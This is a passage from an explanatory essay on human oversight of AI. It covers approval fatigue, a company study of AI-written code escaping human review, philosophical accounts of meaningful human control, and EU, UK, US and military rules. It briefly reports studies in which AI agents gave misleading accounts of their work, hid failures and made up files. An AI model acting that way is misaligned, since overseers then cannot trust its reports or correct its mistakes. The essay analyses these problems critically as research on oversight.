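Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents make these problems worse, and sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument covers both skills that fade over months or years and mistakes that even an expert who has kept all her skills can make in a single afternoon.

Agents often stop to ask their user for permission. If an agent asks 100 times in a day and 99 of the requests are harmless, a user who clicks "approve" without reading will be right 99 times and save some effort each time. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, where people keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them.

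Agents work faster than anyone can review, so even attentive users take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Trusting the plan is risky because agents can give misleading accounts of their work. In another study they cite, agents hid failures by substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or by making up files.

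The user also loses situation awareness, researchers' term for knowing what is going on and what it implies. When a program breaks, a developer who approved it but didn't write it may have to work out from scratch why each part is there.

Poor oversight may produce worse agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approval will favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim, and users will then scrutinise those plans even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show it happening. It is plausible, though, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations.

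The claim that overseeing agents weakens people's skills is the weakest part of Mitchell and colleagues' case. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays or do other tasks, and some comes from developers who said they felt detached from their work. Mitchell and colleagues report no study that measured the same people's skills before and after months of supervising agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

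### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

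Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

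Percentages show only part of the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. The table converts the percentages into rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed capacity for careful review than a decline in reviewers' skill or care, although the number of comments doesn't measure their quality. Reviewers did examine AI-written code. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the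 same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The much larger change was in the number of pull requests that went through the process without any human review, which rose about ninefold (bottom row of the table).

But nothing obvious went wrong. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly.

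The company may have lost little by cutting back on human review, either because human review had never caught much or because the AI reviewers caught just as much. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the reviewers who decide what to merge have become more lenient or been replaced by software. Reversals are better evidence, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes used to contain a serious defect, and colleagues noticed and reversed eight of them. Now 16 contain one, but fewer people read the code, so colleagues notice and reverse only half. The reversal rate is still 0.8%, but the number of unnoticed defects has risen from two to eight.

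He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but they couldn't tell from the records whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that slower problems, such as code becoming hard to maintain, may still be building up. That seems right to me, though the data cover only two years at one unusually AI-friendly company.

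The company adapted mostly by handing review to software as well. As with the loan officer and her model, the second check adds little if the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI author.

### Remedies, and which ones people have tried

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help overseers, including deliberate friction, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors, but they report no trials of their own. Other researchers have tried some of these methods, though rarely to find out whether people keep their skills.

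Friction means making people think before they can accept the machine's answer, for example by having them record their own answer first. In a 2021 experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung scans, also found that reading took about 78 seconds longer per case when radiologists looked at the scan before seeing the AI's marks. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference, but at that rate a radiologist with 40 scans a day would need another 52 minutes. The review says that reading first preserves radiologists' skills, but it doesn't measure this. It's also unclear how the method would work for AI agents, since a reviewer can hardly write down her own version of a 40-step plan.

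Rotation can include switching people between doing a task with AI and doing it without. The Polish colonoscopy centres mixed AI-assisted and unaided work, though not as a remedy, and unaided detection still fell. Okumura's team also studied a mixture of the two and saw no decline. Some unaided work may therefore not be enough, and nobody has established how much would be.

DeBardeleben describes a stricter version, borrowed from aviation and nuclear control, in which an organisation keeps selected steps manual so that people go on practising essential skills. Getting people to comply may be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Those participants were paid online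 workers with no stake in learning the library, but employees with a deadline will be similarly tempted.

Planting errors is the test that has been used longest in practice. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice, much as Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong ratings of mammograms. A company could do the same with an agent's work, but it would need many planted errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate accurately. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 scores 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such scores to judge staff, which would give reviewers a reason to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

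All of these remedies take reviewers' time, which was already short at the company He and colleagues studied. Reviewers there would have needed less to review, or more colleagues, before they could practise unaided or write down their own answers first. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval and saving people's attention for the decisions that need it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes can go in without a human reviewer, and track the code that no person reads any more.

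## What makes human control meaningful

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims that look wrong and recommend stopping the payments. A payment stops only when an officer approves the recommendation. She must approve 200 flagged cases in a seven-hour day, which leaves 126 seconds for each. Her screen shows the claimant's name, a risk score and an "approve" button. She can't open the claimant's file or refuse a recommendation, and she had no say over the criteria the software uses.

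The agency has formal oversight, in which a person is assigned to review a machine's decisions, whether or not the review can change anything. Regular practice without AI would do little for this officer, because she can't act on any mistake she notices. She doesn't control who loses their benefits. The agency could offer her more time, access to the file, the power to refuse or a say over the criteria, but theories of control differ on which of these would help give her control.

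### From weapons to free will

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces it to a 2013 paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three main worries that critics had about autonomous weapons. The weapons might fail to tell civilians from fighters. It might be wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, however accurate it is. And after an unlawful killing there might be nobody to blame, because the commander didn't choose the target and the programmer didn't order the attack. Philosophers call this last worry a responsibility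 gap.

Many scholars and governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" but disagreed about what it required. Some scholars argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought commanders could keep control by following proper procedures when they chose to deploy a weapon, even if nobody took part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance, but they doubt that a commander who follows today's procedures will understand the weapon well enough.

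Their own theory draws on the much older debate about free will. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked when a person is responsible for an action, given that every action may have causes outside the person's control. They answered that she needs "guidance control", which means that the process that led to the action must respond to reasons and must be her own.

Someone with severe agoraphobia might see an injured man in the street, know that she ought to help him, and be unable to leave the house. Her decision doesn't respond even to a strong reason, so she isn't to blame. A brainwashed man may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin chose that method, so she is responsible for the result.

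### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control from processes inside one person's head to processes that include machines and several people. They turn its two parts into two conditions, tracking and tracing, and hold that a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so it would behave differently if either were different. Good results aren't enough to show that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, the classifier was detecting snow instead, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

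The benefits software could fail in the same way. Suppose it flags a widow because 3,000 has arrived in her account. The money is a loan from her brother, which doesn't count as income under the agency's rules, and a letter in her file proves it. But the software doesn't process letters, so it would flag her whether or not the letter existed. It may be right about most claimants and still not respond to a fact that determines whether she is entitled to benefits.

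Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She needn't be the last person to act. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but we can trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink.

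The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, and together they have all the necessary knowledge, but there is still a responsibility gap.

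Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A town could build separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely share a road with cyclists. The cars would then respond well enough to the reasons that matter there, such as not hurting anyone, without a passenger touching the controls. If an engineer understood the cars' limits and accepted responsibility for the design, the system would meet the tracing condition too.

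A person doesn't meet either condition just by pushing a button. The benefits officer has to click no matter what she thinks, so her click doesn't make the outcome depend on any reason, and clicking doesn't give her any understanding of the software. The system might still meet both conditions because of other people, such as the legislators who wrote the rules and an engineer who knows how well the software applies them, but then the agency could remove the officer without losing any control.

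Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may well be in control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, which is why she is guilty of the attack.

### Properties that engineers can build

An instruction to "respond to human moral reasons" is too abstract for an engineer to do much with, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties that are more concrete. It illustrates them with self-driving cars and software that scores video interviews of job applicants.

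One property of meaningful human control is an explicit statement of when people may use the system, covering what it should do as well as what it can do. Everyone knows that a hammer shouldn't be used as a weapon, even though it can be. The limits are less obvious for interview software, so designers have to work them out with the people affected and then keep the system within them.

People and software must also have compatible models of the task and of each other. A car is dangerous if the driver believes the software is steering while the software has left the steering to the driver. In hiring, the software's measure of "teamwork" may have little to do with what the employer means by the word.

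A further property is that people should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have the authority to change. With this property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to stop organisations from using a person as a scapegoat. A manager who signs off hiring software's recommendations without assessing any candidates has the authority to decide but hardly uses her ability to do so.

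The last property is a clear link between what the system does and the people whose decisions led to it. Those people must know at the time that they are responsible, and investigators must be able to find them afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property is stricter than the original tracing condition. They would say tracing had failed if a responsible engineer understood everything but nobody recorded her decisions.

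They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree.

### Whose reasons count

Somebody has to decide which human reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open because they see it as a moral question that depends on the setting. They suggest, for example, that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities rather than its owner's private interpretation of them.

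Veluwenkamp (2022) found a deeper ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

Veluwenkamp argues that it is a mistake to build methods around people's intentions and plans, as other researchers had mostly done, because these are close to motivating reasons, and control means responding to good reasons. A drug addict's behaviour responds to her craving, which motivates her, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If control means responding to good reasons for a person, it should mean the same for a machine.

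Suppose a manager at the benefits agency wants to stop as many payments as possible, and the software does exactly that. The software tracks his intentions well, but not the fact that the widow is entitled to her money.

Normative reasons, though, create a new difficulty for researchers who had hoped to use tracking to find out who is responsible. They reasoned that if a car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is in control and must answer for what it does. But many moral theories hold that at least some reasons are the same for everyone. Classical utilitarians think this of all moral reasons, because they believe everyone should do whatever produces the most happiness. If the widow's hardship is a reason not to stop her payments, it is a reason for the officer, the programmer and the minister alike. Software that responds to it tracks all three people's reasons, so the tracking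 doesn't show which of them is responsible.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters of the theory could deny that reasons are shared in this way, but they would then have to reject some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the philosophy of free will. Or they could use tracking only to judge whether the system responds to the right things, and use tracing alone to find who is responsible. He prefers the last option, which seems the best of the three because it gives up little that the theory needs. However, it relies heavily on tracing, a condition that a system can meet through a single person.

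### Effective overseers

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole system, and an agency might meet them without an overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) focus instead on the individual overseer, arguing that she is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains these conditions in plainer terms. An overseer has causal power if she can influence the system in ways that matter for her goals. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about the situation, the system, the ways she could intervene and what would happen if she did. She has self-control if she can act on her own decisions and keep her attention on the task, and fitting intentions if she intends to do the job properly.

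Someone who has a seizure at her desk loses self-control, and probably also her understanding of the situation and her power to act. But an alert, capable person can have self-control without the other two, as the benefits officer does. Fitting intentions are separate from all three. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation she thinks is wrong, to avoid her manager's blame, has the knowledge and power to correct the machine, but she intends to protect herself. An agency that punishes overrides can therefore make its oversight ineffective without taking away any of the reviewer's powers.

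Taking away a person's choice may also affect how she sees her role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with one. This shows how people felt rather than what they knew, but an overseer who feels that nothing depends on her may have little reason to find out more.

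### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues base their account of control on people's goals rather than on any machine. They define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, and break it down into four requirements.

People must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. A tourist who finds the road to the airport jammed can take another route, book a later flight or call off the trip. If he insists on the original road, he may lose the whole holiday to save a small part of his plan.

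They also need a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Any of these steps can fail. If a bus company uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut, it will miss many elderly passengers, who don't use the app. Its managers may then cut the wrong routes even if they reason carefully from the data.

The third requirement, requisite variety, comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. It means having enough capacity to deal with the situations that are likely to arise. A heater that is powerful enough for an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and one that checks the temperature once a year is useless however powerful it is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. If somebody has set the heater never to run at full power, the unused power doesn't help.

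Finally, the goals of the people and machines doing the work must fit the larger goal well enough, which is called goal alignment. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but whether they also want to learn the guitar doesn't matter. Alignment often conflicts with variety. Strict rules keep drivers close to the company's goals but make it harder for them to find another route when a road is closed.

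Chin and colleagues also imagine a human overseer who is bound to fail because the assembly process she supervises is too complicated for her. She has too much to consider, can't decide, and does nothing. Nobody has broken a rule and no equipment has failed, but the company could have predicted the result when it gave her the job.

### Where the accounts disagree

These researchers are describing different things, so one group may find a loss of control where another finds none.

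Suppose people flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence. Chin and colleagues would say the court is losing control if its judges can no longer reach reliable verdicts. No AI system has taken control from the judges, and they weren't supposed to be supervising one. The software that produced the fakes did what its users wanted, and they may well have understood it and be to blame for the fakes. So applying tracking and tracing to that software would show nothing wrong.

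The disagreement can also go the other way. Imagine a benefits director whose software reliably stops the right payments, and who can change its goals whenever she likes. She seems to be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. But suppose neither she nor anyone else can understand how the software might fail, or expects to be held responsible if it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the agency lacks meaningful control, even while everything is going well.

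Tracking can fail even when results are good. If the software flags people by postcode, and most mistaken payments happen to go to a few postcodes, the agency may save as much money as it hoped even though the software isn't responding to whether a person is entitled to benefits. Chin and colleagues could object that the agency is unprepared for a change in the pattern, but this objection is weaker if the pattern is stable.

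An officer with plenty of time, the full file and the power to refuse may still stop caring and approve everything. Her oversight is then ineffective by Sterz and colleagues' definition. The others might miss this problem, because the software could still be tracking the legislators' reasons, with an engineer who understands it and accepts responsibility, and the agency could be achieving its goals. Whether the officer's indifference matters depends on whether the agency was relying on her to catch mistakes.

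### Two hundred cases a day

At the start, the benefits officer fails nearly every test. Suppose she wants to do the job well, so her intentions are fitting. Suppose also that the programmers think officers catch the mistakes, while the managers accept responsibility but think the software makes hardly any. Then nobody meets the tracing condition. The table shows the effect of changing one feature while keeping the others the same.

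| The only change | Condition met, or closer to being met | What still prevents control |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per case | Self-control; enough time, which is part of requisite variety | She has nothing to read and can't refuse |
| Access to the file | Epistemic access in simple cases; the sensing step of the control loop | She can't act on what she finds |
| Power to refuse | Causal power; the intervention step of the control loop | She can't tell which cases to refuse |
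| A say over the criteria | Goal-setting; tracking, if the new criteria are better | She can't correct a single case |

More time would make it easier for the officer to concentrate, but she would still be looking at only a name and a score. It would also be expensive, because at ten minutes each she can handle 42 cases a day, so the agency would need almost five officers for the same 200 cases.

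With the file, she can find the brother's letter and learn that the widow should keep her benefits, but she still has to approve the recommendation. In terms of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties, she now has the ability to judge the case but not the authority to decide it. The agency's records still name her as the person who approved the recommendation.

The power to refuse gives her authority over what happens, but not the ability to tell which flags are wrong. Suppose that one flag in ten is wrong, or 20 a day. If she refuses 20 flags at random, she will on average save two people from a mistake and keep paying 18 who aren't entitled to the money. If she refuses none, all 20 mistakes go through.

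If she had a say over the criteria instead, she might persuade the agency to record family loans in a form the software can use, so that it stops flagging people like the widow. She would help everyone in that position without reviewing their cases, and the software would follow the agency's rules more closely. But she would still have to approve the remaining flags, including the wrong ones. A seat on the committee also doesn't guarantee that she understands the software or learns how well the new criteria work. To learn that, she would need something like a record of successful appeals.

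Combining the changes does much more than any one of them. With the file and the power to refuse, she may not even need more time on average. If she can recognise a simple case in one minute and 180 of the 200 are simple, they take her three hours. That leaves four hours for the other 20, or 12 minutes each. So 126 seconds per case is too little if she has to give every case the same attention, but it may be enough if she can decide where to spend it. (This assumes that she can keep it up for seven hours, which the evidence on tired reviewers gives reason to doubt.)

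She would then meet all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The software would still ignore letters, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so the software and officer together would respond to the letters. If she also understood the software's weaknesses and knew that claimants could hold her to account, the system would meet the tracing condition through her.

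One of Chin and colleagues' requirements would still be in doubt after all four changes. If her manager judges her by how many payments she stops, her goals at work will still conflict with the agency's goal of paying the right people.

### Objections and replies

Critics have complained for years that meaningful human control is too vague to use. Calvert reports that researchers interpret it differently and that their interpretations seem to be diverging. Tracking is especially hard to measure because it concerns what a system would do if circumstances were different. Tracing depends partly on what people understand, which an organisation can't infer from their job titles.

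Parts of both conditions can still be tested. The agency could copy 100 flagged files, add a letter like the widow's to each copy, and see how often the recommendation changes. If it never does, the software isn't tracking that reason. To check understanding, the agency could ask the responsible manager to predict which cases the software will get wrong, then compare her predictions with the results. Calvert describes a method for scoring how much meaningful control each person involved in automated driving can exert. These tests can expose failures, but they can't show that a system responds to every reason that matters, because nobody can list all those reasons in advance.

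A related complaint is that control comes in degrees, so an organisation can always claim to have enough of it. The researchers mostly agree that control comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues say that the knowledge and power an overseer needs depend on the context. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave open how much of each property is enough. Chin and colleagues think that nobody has absolute control, and they let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably. This standard seems too lenient, since a careless agency could call its own poor results reliable.

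But people can often compare two arrangements without agreeing on a cut-off. The officer with the file and the power to refuse has more control than the officer with neither. An officer who has to approve every case has no control over the outcome, so that arrangement falls below any sensible cut-off. For the hard cases in between, a legislator or regulator may simply have to choose a standard.

An agency could also meet the tracing condition too easily, by sending one manager on a training course, having her sign a statement accepting responsibility, and changing nothing else. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule about authority, if the manager can't change or stop the software, she lacks the authority that her responsibility requires, so her signature makes her a scapegoat.

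A harder objection is that a system could respond to all the right reasons with no person in charge. Suppose that better software reads every letter, applies the rules correctly and adjusts itself when legislators change them, but its builders have left and nobody remaining understands it. Insisting that somebody be responsible may seem pedantic, since the software tracks human reasons better than the officer did.

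Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that such a system isn't under meaningful human control, however well it responds to reasons. They compare it to a brainwashed person who responds to reasons that aren't her own. A critic can accept this as a matter of definition and still ask what anyone has lost, since the agency could compensate a claimant for the software's mistake without finding anyone at fault.

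Their better reply is that tracing, besides finding someone to blame, requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. If the software began to misread a new kind of document, nobody at this agency would know enough to suspect it, and the first sign might be a claimant who couldn't pay her rent. A separate question, about the value of control, is how much this protection is worth if the software makes far fewer mistakes than people do.

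## How law and institutions tell real review from a signature

Under European data protection law, a regulator would probably treat the agency's decisions as fully automated even though the benefits officer signs each one, because she has to approve every recommendation. Lawmakers in several places have written tests of this kind so that an organisation can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee sign them.

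### The European rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples.

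An organisation may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

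The word "solely" would be easy to get around if any human involvement counted. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they last revised in February 2018. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* explains that the guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

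The AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator, breaks this down into conditions an inspector could check. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome. A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision doesn't have that authority, even if he has read the software's prediction that the prisoner will reoffend. The reviewer also needs training in the subject and in the system's limits, so a doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to be in the right specialty. Finally, the reviewer needs to be free from pressure, because managers who have paid for a system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many decisions they can dispute.

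The reviewer must also have the information, tools and time to do the review, and be able to step in before the decision takes effect. A review that ends after the plane has left is of little use to a passenger. Workload can also rule out review. The AEPD imagines someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which is about 21 pages a minute in an eight-hour day.

Most of this matches what Sterz and colleagues ask of an effective overseer. If the benefits agency failed the test, it could still use its software, but it would have to show that one of the exceptions applies, most likely one based on national law, and provide the safeguards that go with it.

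In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a group of Uber drivers whom the company had shut out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

### When the score is already the decision

In the loan examples so far, the bank ran the model and the officer signed. Often a separate company produces the score, and then the bank and that company can each say that the other decides.

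The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down OQ, as the judgment calls her, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

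The judges disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads a bank to refuse a consumer a loan.

The judges argued mainly that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law. Article 22 comes with a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it but generally couldn't provide it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The judges confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. They left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

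The ruling depends heavily on the finding about what banks do in practice, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted soon afterwards. The CJEU gave no figure for how often a client must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A lender who wanted to avoid the rule might tell staff to depart from the score now and then, with or without a reason.

The lender's reason for following the score also doesn't matter. A loan officer has an excellent reason to defer to a model that is right 99% of the time, but the score still determines who gets a loan. This seems right, because the borrower needs to know how the score was produced to spot a mistake in it, and needs this just as much when the bank's trust in the score is reasonable.

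Governments also describe their software as only preparing decisions. *When is a decision automated?* discusses a tool that the UK's Home Office used to sort visa applications. The Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It promised to stop using the tool in August 2020, before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on that defence. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, whether the defence succeeded would depend on how much officials relied on the sorting when they granted or refused visas.

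Article 22 may change, because in late 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members agree on their position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

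### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 sets out when an organisation's decisions count as automated. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further and requires companies to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. These systems include software for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits.

The provider must design such a system so that the overseer can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The benefits agency would fall short because its officer can't refuse anything.

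Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, nor does it require oversight to succeed. A company could give its reviewers a stop button, a manual and training on automation bias, and they might still miss most of the mistakes.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each of them misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the same lookalikes fool them both, they still miss 30%, and the second check catches no additional false matches.

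These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but the EU postponed them. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives 29 June as the date of adoption. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

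### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to predict or evaluate things about a person). A minister can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the regulator, the ICO, put its existing advice under review as a result, according to its page *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*.

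The British wording comes close to what European regulators had said since 2018, though it sounds stricter than "solely". The larger change is that the prohibition now covers mainly decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British bank may therefore automate most loan decisions, as long as it tells applicants and lets them object, get a person to intervene and contest the result. If its reviewers only sign, the bank hasn't broken the law by automating, but it owes applicants these safeguards.

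In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, the bill would also have required a human reviewer to collect other relevant information, such as personnel files or the views of colleagues. In 2026 the state banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

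A ban on AI-only decisions still leaves the question of how much a manager has to do before a decision counts as human. The vetoed bill had a good answer, which was to require the reviewer to find evidence that the software didn't use. A reviewer who has only the software's score can do little but agree with it. If she has to find other evidence, she may learn something that justifies overruling the software, and she leaves a record that a court can read.

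### Weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, and armed forces work to different standards. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets.

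Roorda took a similar view in the debate on meaningful human control. It makes sense for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, since nobody could approve each shot in time. But the standard has no minimum, so an outsider can rarely show that a commander has failed to meet it.

A person may approve every target and still exercise very little judgment. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He based the report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

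The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

Outsiders can't settle the factual dispute. But if the officers' account is accurate, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes. Checking each target's sex would catch any women among those mistakes but none of the men wrongly marked as militants. The check therefore wouldn't establish what matters most in law, which is whether the target is a fighter.

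Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference of the treaty's members in 2026. A draft the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group works by consensus, so a single government can block stricter wording, and wording that every government can accept is likely to be about as flexible as the American wording. Governments would still have to turn the elements into binding law.

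### Green's case against relying on oversight

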